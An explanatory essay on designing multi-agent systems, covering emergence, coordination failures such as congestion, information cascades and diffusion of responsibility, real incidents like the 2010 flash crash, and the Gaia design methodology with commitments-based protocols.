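# Designing multi-agent systems: why groups of agents behave differently from single agents, and what designers can do about it

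## What a multi-agent system is, and what is decided before it is built

A multi-agent system is a set of agents, each deciding for itself, whose actions affect one another because they share a task, a resource or an environment. Examples include robots that use the same warehouse aisles, trading programs in one market, and several copies of a language model working on the same piece of software. The theory comes from computer science and draws heavily on economics, operations research and philosophy. It addresses the practical problem that agents that work well alone can fail together, and that a group can behave in ways that no member does alone.

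A warehouse with two loading bays and ten delivery agents is enough to illustrate most of the ideas. Each agent brings goods to the warehouse and picks a bay for itself. The more agents pick the same bay, the longer each of them waits.

### Agents and groups of agents

An agent is a program or robot that observes its surroundings and chooses its own actions towards a goal. *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) gives the classic list of four properties. Autonomy means that the agent acts without direct intervention from people or other agents, and has some control over its actions and internal state. Social ability means that it exchanges messages with other agents. Reactivity means that it responds promptly to changes in its surroundings, and pro-activeness means that it takes the initiative towards a goal instead of only responding. A delivery agent that watches both queues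 and sets off early to beat the rush has every property except social ability, which it gains once it can message the other nine agents.

Definitions written for language models are close to this one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that acts, observes the effect of its actions and uses that feedback to adapt how it acts. It divides a language-model agent into the model itself and a "harness", the ordinary code around the model. The harness builds the prompts, calls outside tools, tracks the state of the work and runs the loop of reasoning, acting and observing. So a designer who cannot retrain the model can still change a good deal about the agent by changing the harness.

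There is no agreed definition of a multi-agent system. In their graduate textbook *Multiagent Systems*, Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) don't give a precise definition because the existing ones contradict one another. They loosely define it as several autonomous entities with diverging information, diverging interests, or both. This definition is useful because it separates two sources of trouble. Ten delivery agents that belong to one firm may have the same interest but different information, if some can see the queue at the left bay and others can't. Ten agents from ten rival firms are likely to differ in both information and interests.

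It also matters who builds the agents. In a closed system, one designer or team knows every agent in advance and builds them all to cooperate, so the agents can trust each other's messages. Zambonelli, Jennings and Wooldridge, in *Organisational Abstractions for the Analysis and Design of Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of a painting line for metal parts, where separate agents control the spraying, heat treatment and cooling, and together keep the parts moving at an even pace. In an open system, agents with many different owners come and go, and the designer has to allow for unfamiliar agents that pursue their own ends. The same paper illustrates this with peer review for an academic conference, where each agent acts for an author, a reviewer or a committee member. An author might try to review their own paper, or a committee member might try to get away with fewer papers than their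 share.

Agents in a closed system usually share a goal, but they don't have to. A single firm can own all ten delivery agents and reward each for its own speed, which creates ten private goals inside a closed system, perhaps without the firm realizing it. When agents share a goal, the whole group has one problem, and the difficulty lies in dividing the work. If their goals are private, each agent acts to raise its own utility, a measure of how good an outcome is for that agent.

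Once goals are private, the usual way to predict where a group might settle is to look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent gains by changing only its own. If ten delivery agents use two equally fast bays, five at each bay is an equilibrium, because any agent that switched would be the sixth at the other bay and wait longer.

### Emergence and self-organisation

Emergent behaviour is a pattern of the whole group that arises from interaction between its members and is not present in any one of them. A traffic jam is an everyday example. Writers on multi-agent systems have often used "emergence" and "self-organisation" as synonyms, and *Emergence Versus Self-Organisation* (De Wolf and Holvoet, 2005) reviews the literature to distinguish them.

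Under their definition, emergence requires a coherent pattern across the whole system that arises over time from interactions between the parts. The pattern must be new relative to the parts, meaning that no individual part holds a representation of it. Agents that run side by side without interacting don't produce emergence. The parts and the pattern also influence each other. Foraging ants, for example, lay a chemical trail between nest and food, and the trail then steers the ants. The pattern persists as its parts change, as when cars leave a traffic jam and others join it while the jam stays where it is.

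*Self-Organisation and Emergence in MAS* (Di Marzo Serugendo, Gleizes and Karageorgos, 2006) describes a case much closer to the loading bays. Robots carry boxes from one room to another through two corridors. Two robots cannot pass each other inside a corridor, nobody has assigned a direction to either corridor, and each robot perceives only what is near it. When the programmers gave the robots a cooperative attitude, the robots came to use each corridor for a particular direction.

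Emergent behaviour can still be understood from the behaviour of the parts, as long as one studies them within the whole system. De Wolf and Holvoet consider it a serious misunderstanding to think that the parts leave the collective behaviour out. Examining each part by itself is not enough, however. A test of one delivery agent in an empty yard can establish that it drives safely and picks the shorter queue, but it can't show how queues form, because there are no other agents to form them. Testing the same agent in a yard with nine others may show this.

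De Wolf and Holvoet define self-organisation as an adaptive process in which a system acquires and maintains structure without control from outside. The system may take in data from outside, but not instructions about how to organise. Whether a system is self-organising therefore depends on where one draws its boundary. A computer organises itself if it configures its own drivers when someone plugs in a new device, but not if the user has to install them. A team of language-model agents whose user reassigns the work halfway through is self-organising only if the user counts as part of the system.

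Self-organisation and emergence can each occur without the other. Suppose one agent in a team holds the plan and directs the rest, and the team can elect a new leader when another agent suits the job better. The team organises itself because the control comes from inside, but its overall behaviour is not emergent because one member holds the plan for the whole. De Wolf and Holvoet use a gas as an example of emergence without self-organisation. The volume of a gas is emergent because it results from attraction and repulsion between its particles, but a gas in a stationary state is not organising itself because it gains no order over time.

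Not everyone accepted the second case. AgentLink, a European forum group on agent research, spent 18 months agreeing on definitions and held that emergence implies self-organisation, as Di Marzo Serugendo, Gleizes and Karageorgos (2005) reported in *Self-organization in multi-agent systems*. The gas contradicts this. In their 2006 paper, the same three researchers accepted that each can occur without the other, which seems the better position, although the two mostly occur together in engineered systems. The group's definition of self-organisation is similar to the one above: a system changes its own organisation while it runs, without an explicit command from outside. The group also distinguished strong self-organisation, which has no central control, from weak self-organisation, which allows a centre inside the system. A termite colony is an example of the weak kind when the queen's chemical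 signal fixes how far from her the workers build their arches.

An engineer can read a plan that a leader holds, but an emergent pattern isn't written down in any agent, so the engineer has to reason about the interactions or watch them happen. The forum group noted that emergent behaviour can be desirable or undesirable.

### The design level

The design level consists of the decisions designers make before anyone writes code. Zambonelli and colleagues argue that analysts should first establish what skills, interactions and constraints the job requires. Only then should designers choose a form of organisation and derive the detailed roles from it, because committing to one structure early can block later improvements. They add that software which supports a human organisation need not copy that organisation's structure.

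Designers make seven kinds of decisions before building a multi-agent system. Software engineers have traditionally dealt with the first four and the last, while economists focus more on rewards and information.

- Tasks: what work there is, how it divides, and which pieces have to wait for others.
- Roles: who is responsible for what, and with which permissions. A role is separate from the agent that fills it, so "cooling stage" on the painting line is the same role whichever program runs it. In Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026), the price of unclear roles is duplicated work, with people running private fleets of agents that each track the same metrics.
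- Messages: who may talk to whom, about what and in what order. Engineers call a set of such rules an interaction protocol. The delivery agents might have to announce a bay before driving to it, or they might have no means of talking at all.
- Authority: who assigns work and who can overrule whom. One master may hand out jobs and balance the load, a group of equals may sort it out among themselves, or there may be several layers of command.
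- Rewards: what each agent gains from each outcome. Paying a delivery agent for its own speed is one choice, and paying all ten for the total time that the group takes is another.
- Information: what each agent can observe. The agents could see live queue lengths, or yesterday's averages, or only the bay in front of them.
- Limits on the whole: what must never happen, whoever does it. Zambonelli and colleagues call these organisational rules.

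Organisational rules are the easiest of these to leave out, because a description of the individual roles has no natural place for them. At the conference, no agent may be both author and reviewer of the same paper. An agent can perform both roles perfectly and still break that rule. Similarly, the even pace of the painting line is a single requirement on the whole line, although a designer could write the required speed into every stage. In an open system, such rules also determine which newcomers may enter, what position they take up and which kinds of self-interested behaviour the organisation has to prevent.

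Today's teams of language-model agents involve all of these choices, although a user may make them in a sentence of plain English or accept the defaults. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the documentation for an experimental feature of its coding tool, describes a typical arrangement. One session, the lead, starts the other agents, hands out tasks and combines the results. Each teammate has its own context window, the text a model can take into account at one time, so what one agent has read does not automatically reach the others. They coordinate through mailboxes, which are files on the user's disk, and usually through a shared task list as well. A teammate cannot claim a task until the tasks it depends on are complete, and a file lock stops two teammates from claiming the same task at once. A simpler arrangement uses subagents, which mainly report back to the main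 agent that manages all the work. Users can also add a small organisational rule, such as a check that stops an agent from marking a task as complete. The lead can have less authority than it appears to. A teammate in planning mode sends its plan to the lead for approval, but the software approves the plan on arrival, without the lead reviewing it.

### Five views of how to design a group

People who build or study these systems disagree about where the effort should go. Their positions fall roughly into five views.

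- Specify the cooperation first: designers should write down roles, protocols and organisational rules before they build any agent, as in Gaia, the method that Zambonelli, Jennings and Wooldridge (2003), in *Developing multiagent systems*, set out in detail.
- Simulate the group first: designers should run a model of the whole group and adjust it until it behaves, since for some self-organising systems, as Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues hold, no one can prove beforehand that the wanted behaviour will appear.
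- Change incentives and information: designers should take the agents as they are and work on what Poole and Mackworth, in *Multiagent Framework*, call the mechanism, meaning the actions open to each agent and how those actions lead to outcomes, and on what each agent can see.
- Build cooperation into the agents: designers should give each agent habits or training that make it a good partner in whatever group it joins, as with the robots in the corridors.
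- Use one agent: designers should form a group only where it earns its cost, and Anthropic itself advises that a single session or subagents work better for sequential tasks, for edits to the same file and for work with many dependencies.

A project can combine these views, and most projects probably should. The views still conflict, mostly over three questions.

One question is whether anyone can know a group's behaviour in advance. If a designer can derive it from the roles and rules, most of the effort should go into specifying them. If not, the effort should go into simulation, because a written specification is then mostly a record of what the designer hopes the group will do.

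Another question is whether good conduct carries over from an agent to a team. The case for building cooperation into each agent depends heavily on the answer, as does the common practice of testing a model alone and then deploying it in groups. The definition of emergence gives some reason to doubt that good conduct carries over, but it can't show how much a team's conduct will differ from its members' for any particular kind of agent.

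The last question is whether more capable agents remove the problem. A sufficiently capable agent might predict what the other nine will do and choose its bay accordingly, or it might do the whole job without a group. Ten very capable agents with private goals might also just become better at pursuing those goals, leaving the queue at the bay as long as before.

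## Why agents that work well alone can fail together

At least five mechanisms can make a group fail even when each member chooses sensibly. Congestion and diffusion of responsibility arise mainly when agents have private goals and each considers only the burden on itself. Delayed signals, information cascades and correlated choice can also hurt a team that shares a goal, so rewarding everyone for the group's success won't reliably prevent these three problems.

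### Congestion

Suppose the warehouse's two bays differ. Bay A is narrow, so when x agents use it, each takes x minutes. Bay B always takes 10 minutes, however many agents use it. An agent alone in the yard picks bay A and finishes in 1 minute, the best result it could get.

Now all ten agents arrive, and each picks whichever bay is quicker for itself. If all ten choose bay A, each waits 10 minutes, for a total of 100. No agent gains by switching, because bay B takes 10 minutes too, so this is an equilibrium. If five of them used bay B instead, the five at A would take 5 minutes each and the five at B would still take 10, so the total would fall to 75 without anyone waiting longer than before.

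The waste comes from a cost that the agents don't count. The tenth agent to join bay A spends 10 minutes there and adds a minute to the wait of each of the other nine, so its choice costs the group 19 minutes. At bay B it would cost the group 10. The agent only compares its own 10 minutes at A with its own 10 minutes at B, and has no reason to move. (A difference reward, which pays an agent the group's result minus what the result would have been without it, would charge it for all 19.)

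The economist Arthur Pigou described a two-road version of this problem in 1920. The modern measure of the inefficiency is the price of anarchy, which is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. The definition uses the worst equilibrium because there can be several. At the loading bays, nine agents at A and one at B is also an equilibrium, with a total of 91 minutes. The worst equilibrium takes 100 minutes and the lowest possible total is 75, so the price of anarchy is 100/75, or 4/3.

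Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that if the delay on every road rises in a straight line with traffic, agents choosing their own fastest routes spend at most 4/3 of the minimum possible total time, in any network. Their proof assumes a very large number of agents, each with a negligible share of the traffic, so it doesn't strictly cover a yard with ten. The 4/3 limit also depends heavily on delay rising in a straight line. If bay A instead clogs suddenly, with a delay that grows with the fourth power of the number of agents, the delay is still 10 minutes for ten agents but only about 2.4 minutes for seven. The agents still spend a total of 100 minutes if all ten use bay A, but only about 47 with the best split, which sends seven there. With steeper curves, the ratio can grow without limit.

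The mathematician Dietrich Braess discovered that extra capacity can make matters worse. Roughgarden and Tardos illustrate this with an example, scaled here to ten agents. Two routes cross the warehouse. Each has a narrow aisle, which takes x minutes when x agents use it, and a long corridor, which always takes 10 minutes. The aisle comes first on one route and last on the other. Five agents take each route, and every trip takes 15 minutes. Then the owner opens a door that leads straight from the end of the first aisle to the start of the second. An aisle never takes longer than a corridor, so all ten agents now use both aisles, and every trip takes 20 minutes. No agent can shorten its own trip by going back to its old route.

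This kind of congestion arises only when each agent pursues its own goal. An agent that cared about the group's total would leave bay A whenever six or more agents were using it, and if the agents moved one at a time, the group would settle at five and five. The congestion can still arise when a single owner runs all the agents, even if that owner chooses the routes. Roughgarden and Tardos point out that a network protocol produces the same equilibrium if it picks the quickest path for each user.

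### Delayed signals

In another version of this example, the two bays are equal, and each takes x minutes when x agents use it. If the agents split evenly, they spend 50 minutes in total. They can't see the current queues, but every hour they get a report on the previous hour's queues, and each agent goes to the bay where the queue was shorter.

A small imbalance in the first hour sends all ten agents to the same bay. The next report shows one crowded bay and one empty bay, so all ten switch. They keep switching together, taking a combined 100 minutes every hour, twice what an even split would take. The rule works well for one agent if the other nine stay where they are, because it moves to the empty bay and finishes in a minute. The rule fails here because all ten agents follow it.

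A shared goal doesn't help here. An agent that wants the lowest total for the group would also leave a bay with ten agents for an empty one if it expected the others to stay put. Fresher information would help if the agents chose one at a time and could see the earlier choices. If they all chose at once, live queue lengths would produce the same swing, only faster. The agents do much better if they ignore the report and each flip a coin, which gives an average total of 55 minutes.

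More information can hurt language-model agents in a similar way. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026), ten copies of a small model tended to do worse in a crowding game when they could see more of each other's past choices.

Outdated information also contributed to a large cloud outage in October 2025, in a system whose parts all had the same aim. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how the company kept the internet addresses of a database service up to date. Three copies of one program ran independently in separate locations, so the system could survive losing any of them. Each copy picked up the latest plan of addresses, checked once that it was newer than the plan in force, and then applied it one entry at a time.

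On the night of October 19, one copy was unusually delayed partway through its list. Meanwhile, a second copy applied a much newer plan and started a routine clean-up of old ones. The slow copy then reached the service's main entry point in that region and overwrote the new plan with its old one, relying on a check that had been correct when made but was now out of date. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and this removed every address behind the entry point. It also left the records in a state that none of the three copies could repair.

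Engineers restored the addresses after more than two and a half hours, but further failures in services that depended on the database lasted until the following afternoon. AWS traced the outage to a hidden defect in the timing between the copies. Checking a plan before applying it and deleting old plans are both sensible steps. The failure could happen only if one copy overwrote the plan while another was deleting old ones, so a test of a single copy would not have shown it.

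### Information cascades

Agents can also go wrong by learning from each other. Suppose a hundred agents decide, one after another, which of two roads to the warehouse is open. Each has private evidence, such as a traffic report, that is right two times in three, and can see which road the earlier agents took but not their evidence. Later agents may then copy the earlier choices and disregard their own evidence. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch analysed this kind of situation in 1992 and called the result an informational cascade.

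The first agent follows its own evidence. The second can work out what that evidence was from the first agent's choice. If the second agent's own evidence agrees, it takes the same road. If not, it has one piece of evidence each way and, by assumption, follows its own. Suppose the first two agents both took the north road, and the third agent's evidence favours the south road. The third agent has two pieces of evidence for north and one for south, so it goes north. It would have gone north whatever its own evidence, so the fourth agent can't learn anything from its choice. The fourth agent is therefore in the same position as the third, and it and every later agent go north, whatever their evidence.

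The first two agents are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. In the remaining 4/9 of cases they disagree, their evidence cancels out, and the third agent decides as if it were the first. The group is therefore four times as likely to settle on the right road as on the wrong one, so one sequence in five ends up wrong.

That is better than a single agent, which is wrong one time in three, but a hundred agents could do much better. If 101 agents with the same quality of evidence voted independently, the majority would be wrong about three times in ten thousand. A cascade leaves nearly all of that evidence unused, because on average fewer than four agents reveal theirs before it starts. Its error rate is close to that of an independent vote among five agents, which is wrong 21% of the time.

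The cascade forms even when all the agents are trying to get the right answer and none gains from another's mistake. An agent that follows the crowd improves its own chance of being right, but its choice gives later agents no new information.

Cascades are fragile, however. A long run of agents choosing north may depend on north having just two more pieces of evidence in its favour than south. If a later agent announced its evidence as well as its choice, and that evidence favoured south, the lead would shrink to one and the next agent could follow its own evidence again. Designers can therefore do a lot to prevent or break cascades by having agents report what they observed along with what they concluded, or by having them vote before they see anyone else's vote.

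Letting agents talk freely doesn't reliably lead them to the right decision. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of language-model agents discussed a choice and often voted for the wrong option, even though they had all the necessary facts between them.

### Diffusion of responsibility

Suppose a loading bay door jams. Any agent can stop and report it, which takes 5 minutes. If none does, every agent loses 20 minutes. A lone agent will always report the door, because 5 minutes is less than 20. In a group, each agent would rather have another agent report it.

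Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed this as a game. Archetti (2009), in *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group*, works through the solution using animals deciding whether to raise the alarm about a predator. If the group has agreed in advance who reports, it is an equilibrium for that agent to report while the rest do not. If the agents are all alike and can't coordinate, each reports with some probability in the equilibrium that treats them equally.

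For an agent to be willing to leave its choice to chance, reporting and ignoring must cost it the same on average. Reporting costs c, here 5 minutes. Ignoring costs L, here 20 minutes, but only if all the others ignore the door as well. If g is the probability that any one agent ignores it and there are n agents, the two costs are equal when

g^(n−1) = c/L.

So whatever the size of the group, each agent faces a 25% chance that none of the others will report. The probability that nobody reports at all is g^n, or

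(c/L)^(n/(n−1)).

A single agent would always report the door. With two agents, each ignores it 25% of the time, and nobody reports it about 6% of the time. With nine, those figures rise to 84% and 21%. As the group grows further, the chance that nobody reports it approaches 25%.

Shared interests greatly reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Archetti extends the formula to relatives, who partly share each other's gains and losses. For nine agents that care about the others' losses as much as their own, the formula gives a probability of about 2% that nobody reports the door. But on average, more than three of them stop to report it, which duplicates work.

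Coordination can remove both problems. Florida scrub jays, which live in family groups, take turns watching for predators, with little overlap. Software designers can get the same effect by giving one agent the job.

*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) introduced the idea of diffusion of responsibility and provides the best-known evidence of it in people. Students in separate rooms joined a discussion over an intercom. The other voices they heard were recordings, one of which simulated a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear, 85% reported the seizure before the voice cut off, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were. The sample was small, with 52 students across these three conditions, but the difference is large.

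This did not necessarily leave the victim worse off, because a larger group also contains more people who might help. If each of five listeners has a 31% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one does is about 84%, almost the same as for one person alone. But the larger group was slower. Darley and Latané calculated that 45 seconds into the seizure, a single bystander would have gone for help about half the time, while no one in a group of five would have done so.

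A later experiment casts more doubt on the formula. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) had people play the game in groups of various sizes in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*. Individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but larger groups were more likely to have at least one volunteer, contrary to the theory. Random variation in people's choices can explain this, since a large group is likely to contain someone who volunteers anyway.

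The claim that each member does less in a larger group therefore seems well supported, but it is much less certain that the group as a whole fails more often. Identical programs might have less of the random variation that helped the human groups, though that is a guess. Researchers have begun to directly measure diffusion of responsibility in teams of language-model agents.

### Correlated choice

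People often add members to a group for safety. If each of three checkers misses a damaged pallet one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only one time in a thousand. But if the checkers are copies of one program looking at the same picture, they are likely to miss the same pallets. If they always agree, all three will miss the damage one time in ten, which is no better than using one checker.

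Most real groups fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose n agents each estimate how long a delivery will take, and the group uses the average. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two agents, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. The variance of the average, which measures how widely its errors spread, is then this fraction of the variance of a single estimate:

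1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ.

If ten equally reliable agents make independent errors, averaging their answers reduces the error variance to 0.1 of a single agent's. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the fraction is 0.55, so averaging all ten helps less than averaging two independent agents. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the fraction can't fall below 0.5. If the correlation is 1, the average is exactly as unreliable as one agent.

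Secret voting protects a group against cascades, in which agents start with independent evidence but copy each other instead of using it. It doesn't protect against correlated choice, because identical agents that see the same evidence would cast the same vote anyway. In the warehouse example, the majority of the 101 voters was almost never wrong because their errors were independent. If all 101 ran the same program on the same traffic report, the majority would be wrong one time in three, as often as a single voter.

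Correlated choices can also cause crowding when agents need to spread out. If ten copies of a program see two equally empty bays, and the program picks the left bay in a tie, all ten go left, even if they share exactly the same goal. The agents need a way to break the tie differently, such as using serial numbers to send odd-numbered agents left and even-numbered agents right, or having each agent choose at random. Being alike is an advantage when agents must all make the same choice, such as where to meet.

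Copies of one language model can behave surprisingly alike, even though there is some randomness in their output. When 30 agents on the same model started building a game together, Anthropic found that 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name.

### The flash crash of 2010

On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. CNNMoney (2010) reported that the Dow Jones industrial average, an index of large US companies, fell nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value. Many of the traders were automated programs with different owners and private goals.

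Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, investigated the crash and traced its start to one large seller. Their findings appear in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), and *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes them at length. At 2:32 p.m., in an already unsettled market, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. It used an automated program set to target sales of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

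Selling more only when others are trading more is less cautious than it looks, because volume is an unreliable guide to how many buyers want to keep what they buy. If trading programs pass the same contracts back and forth, volume rises even though nobody has taken the contracts off the market. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very quickly and keep only small holdings, were among the first to buy what the fund was selling, and as volume rose, the fund's program sold faster.

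By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Waiting buy orders for the E-mini had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. Prices of individual shares also fell, which triggered sell orders that investors had placed in advance. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

At least two of the mechanisms above seem to have been at work. The selling program reacted to a slightly outdated signal that its own sales had helped produce. The advance sell orders all responded in the same way to the same fall in prices, much like copies of one program would.

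Kirilenko and colleagues compared trading during the crash with trading on the three days before it and found that the high-frequency traders had not changed their pattern of trading as prices fell. These traders had behaved in much the same way earlier in the week, when there was no crash.

A simpler explanation, which needs less feedback between programs, is that the order may have been far too big for the high-frequency traders and similar intermediaries to absorb. Their combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts over the four days, and the order was to sell 75,000. Both explanations could be true, and the size of the order probably mattered a great deal. Researchers have also disputed how aggressively the fund's program sold.

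The E-mini stopped falling after the exchange's safeguard, a rule for the whole market, automatically paused trading for five seconds at 2:45:28. When trading resumed, prices steadied, and by 3:08 the E-mini had nearly returned to its price before the drop.

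## The case for specifying cooperation first

None of the ten agents at the crowded bay was faulty, so one response is to leave the agents unchanged and design how they interact. In this approach, a designer specifies cooperation separately from the programs that will carry it out. Michael Wooldridge, Nicholas Jennings and Franco Zambonelli developed the idea as a branch of software engineering. Munindar Singh worked on the commitments agents make to each other by exchanging messages, and Virginia and Frank Dignum worked on norms and contracts.

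One argument for specifying cooperation first is that the relationships between agents matter as much as the agents themselves. Zambonelli, Jennings and colleagues point out in *Agent-Oriented Software Engineering for Internet Applications* that a designer can change how a group behaves by altering only how its members relate to each other. If a dispatcher assigned bays to the ten delivery agents, they could finish sooner with the same driving code.

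Another reason to specify cooperation first is predictability. Vázquez-Salceda, Dignum and Dignum argue in *Organizing Multiagent Systems* that if a group's behaviour simply emerges from agents pursuing their own goals, nobody can predict it or easily manage it from outside, which is unacceptable in a hospital or a police force. They therefore specify the goals of the whole system independently of the agents' goals. Why an agent wants a role often doesn't matter to the designer, as long as some agent is able and willing to take it on.

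Specifying cooperation first also makes both the organisation and the individual agents simpler to design, because it separates the two tasks. DeLoach (2002), in *Modeling Organizational Rules in the Multiagent Systems Engineering Methodology*, notes that designers traditionally build the rules of interaction into the agents, which mixes the design of the organisation with the design of each program.

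### Gaia, step by step

Gaia turns this view into a procedure. Wooldridge, Jennings and Kinny described the first version in *A Methodology for Agent-Oriented Analysis and Design*. They intended it for systems of fewer than a hundred agents with no true conflict between them, where the aim is a good overall result even if it is not the best one for some parts of the system. In 2003 Zambonelli and colleagues extended Gaia to open systems. The steps below follow the later version, using the academic conference as the example.

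Analysts start by splitting the system into sub-organisations. A conference has one for receiving papers, one for reviewing them and one for publishing the proceedings, each with different people. The analysts then describe the environment, which is everything the agents can perceive or act on. For a conference, this is mainly papers and review forms.

Next the analysts list roles and interactions, which are preliminary because nobody has yet decided how to run the conference. Any conference needs people to assign papers, review them, collect the reviews and decide which to accept. DeLoach, who uses a related method called MaSE, deliberately leaves "chair" and "committee member" off the list of roles, because those positions combine several jobs that another conference might divide differently. For each interaction, the analysts record its purpose, who starts it, who responds, what information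 goes in and out, and what processing the initiator does. They don't yet fix the sequence of messages. The analysis ends with the organisational rules, which constrain the conference as a whole.

The designers choose a structure only at this point. As Zambonelli and colleagues describe, the chair of a small conference can give papers directly to committee members to review. At a large conference, the chair divides the papers among the members, who each find outside reviewers for their share. The same analysis works for both structures, which helps when a conference outgrows its old one from one year to the next.

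The painting line involves a similar choice. The natural structure follows the line itself, with the stages as equals that exchange messages with their neighbours. But if a problem needs all the stages to coordinate, a chain of equals may take too long to solve it while paint is drying, so a designer may prefer to add a coordinator. After choosing the structure, the designers complete the roles and interactions, keeping the parts that depend on the structure separate from the parts that don't.

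The last phase maps the roles onto programs. An agent model groups the roles into types of agent and sets how many of each type will run, so one program might both assign papers and collect reviews. A services model lists the functions that each type offers. Gaia leaves the programming to conventional methods. In *The Gaia2JADE Process for Multi-Agent Systems Development*, Moraitis and Spanoudakis explain how to program a Gaia design in JADE, a Java framework for agents, based on their experience of building a system of electronic services for mobile users. Their project is evidence that people can build working software this way, but it doesn't show that Gaia leads to better software, because they didn't compare it with an alternative.

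### One role in full

Gaia describes each role in a schema, a short form with fixed headings. Wooldridge and colleagues illustrate the schema with an agent that keeps an office supplied with coffee.

| Heading | The CoffeeFiller role |
|---|---|
| Description | Keeps the pot full and tells the workers when there is fresh coffee |
| Protocols | Fill, InformWorkers, CheckStock, AwaitEmpty |
| Permissions | Can read which machine to fill and whether it is full or empty; can change the stock level |
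| Liveness | (Fill . InformWorkers . CheckStock . AwaitEmpty)^ω |
| Safety | coffeeStock > 0 |

The liveness rule sets out what must happen and in what order. A dot means "followed by", and ω means the sequence repeats forever. So the agent fills the pot, tells the workers, checks the stock, waits until the pot is empty and starts again. Other symbols mark a choice between two steps, an optional step, or steps that overlap in time.

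The safety rule sets out what must hold at every moment. Here, the stock of coffee must never run out. A role usually needs both kinds of rule. An agent that never bought anything would satisfy a safety rule against overspending but be useless as a shopping agent.

Even this small schema has a gap, because the agent must never let the coffee run out, yet none of its four protocols is obviously a way to buy more. Moraitis and Spanoudakis advise developers to define what the agent does when a safety condition fails, such as messaging an administrator.

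### Rules that belong to no role

The conference also needs rules that don't fit into any one schema. DeLoach takes up seven of them from earlier work on Gaia. Four restrict who does what:

- Each paper has at least three reviewers.
- No reviewer reviews the same paper twice.
- No author reviews their own paper.
- No author collects the reviews of their own paper.

The other three concern what happens over time. Every paper received for review must eventually get a review, nobody may submit a review before receiving the paper, and nobody may decide on a paper before enough reviews are in.

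Rules like these can look redundant until one tries to break them. Having three reviewers doesn't stop one of them from sending in two reviews, so the second rule is necessary as well. In logical notation, the third rule is

Plays(i, author(p)) ⇒ □ ¬Plays(i, reviewer(p)),

for every agent i and paper p. The box means "always" and ¬ means "not", so an agent that is the author of a paper can never become its reviewer.

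Such rules are surprisingly hard to get right. To express the third rule in terms of messages that a computer can check, DeLoach treats the author as whichever agent submitted the paper, so a co-author who didn't submit it could review it without breaking the formal rule. In the last rule, the formula requires more than two reviews before a decision, but DeLoach's explanation in English requires at least two. A program built from the formula would wait for a third review, while one built from the explanation might not. Writing the rules down made it possible to spot both mistakes before anyone used the rules to run a conference. Designers can also prove theorems about a precise specification, within limits.

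### Messages and commitments

Agents with different owners need a shared set of messages. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) published the main standards for these messages around the turn of the century. Moraitis and Spanoudakis describe FIPA's simplest pattern, the request, in which one agent asks another to do something. The second agent replies that it agrees, refuses or did not understand. If it agrees, it later reports whether it succeeded.

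The Contract Net, which Reid Smith published in 1980, is an older protocol for deciding who does a job in the first place. It works like a call for tenders:

1. An agent with a task to place, the manager, sends out an announcement. This describes the task, who is eligible, what a bid should contain and when bidding closes.
2. Each eligible agent compares the task with any others on offer, and may send a bid that describes its relevant abilities.
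3. The manager compares the bids and sends an award to the agent it prefers, which becomes the contractor.
4. The contractor does the work. It can send interim reports along the way, and it sends a final report with the result. The manager can end the contract early with a termination message.

A contractor can split its task and announce the parts, and so become a manager itself. An agent is therefore a manager or contractor only within a particular contract. FIPA's later version adds explicit refusals from agents that decline to bid and rejections for those that lose, so agents don't have to infer the meaning of a missing reply.

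Under the protocol, an agent with room for one job might bid on two because it expects to lose at least one, and then win both. Whether it has done anything wrong depends on what a bid commits it to, which the order of the messages doesn't determine.

Singh's work addresses this question. He objected to the way FIPA defined the meaning of messages, which relied on what the sender believes and intends. Nobody outside an agent can check its beliefs, especially if a competitor wrote the agent. Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create, which have the form

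C(debtor, creditor, condition, result).

In a commitment, the debtor owes the creditor a result if a condition comes true. For example, a bid could create the commitment C(bidder, manager, manager awards the task, bidder completes it). If an agent bids on two jobs, wins both and completes only one, it has broken a commitment, and anyone who saw the messages can tell.

Commitments are also more flexible than a fixed sequence of messages. The creditor can release the debtor or pass its claim to another agent, and the debtor can delegate the work. Agents can take shortcuts the designer never thought of, provided they keep their commitments or properly undo them.

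### Specifying the loading bays

When the yard's bays are unequal, all ten agents can end up at the narrow bay A, even though sending five to each bay would cut their total time from 100 minutes to 75.

A designer can write this split as a safety rule that at most five agents hold a slot at bay A at once. The yard also needs a liveness rule that every agent that asks for a slot eventually gets one at A or B, because granting no slots at all would satisfy the safety rule.

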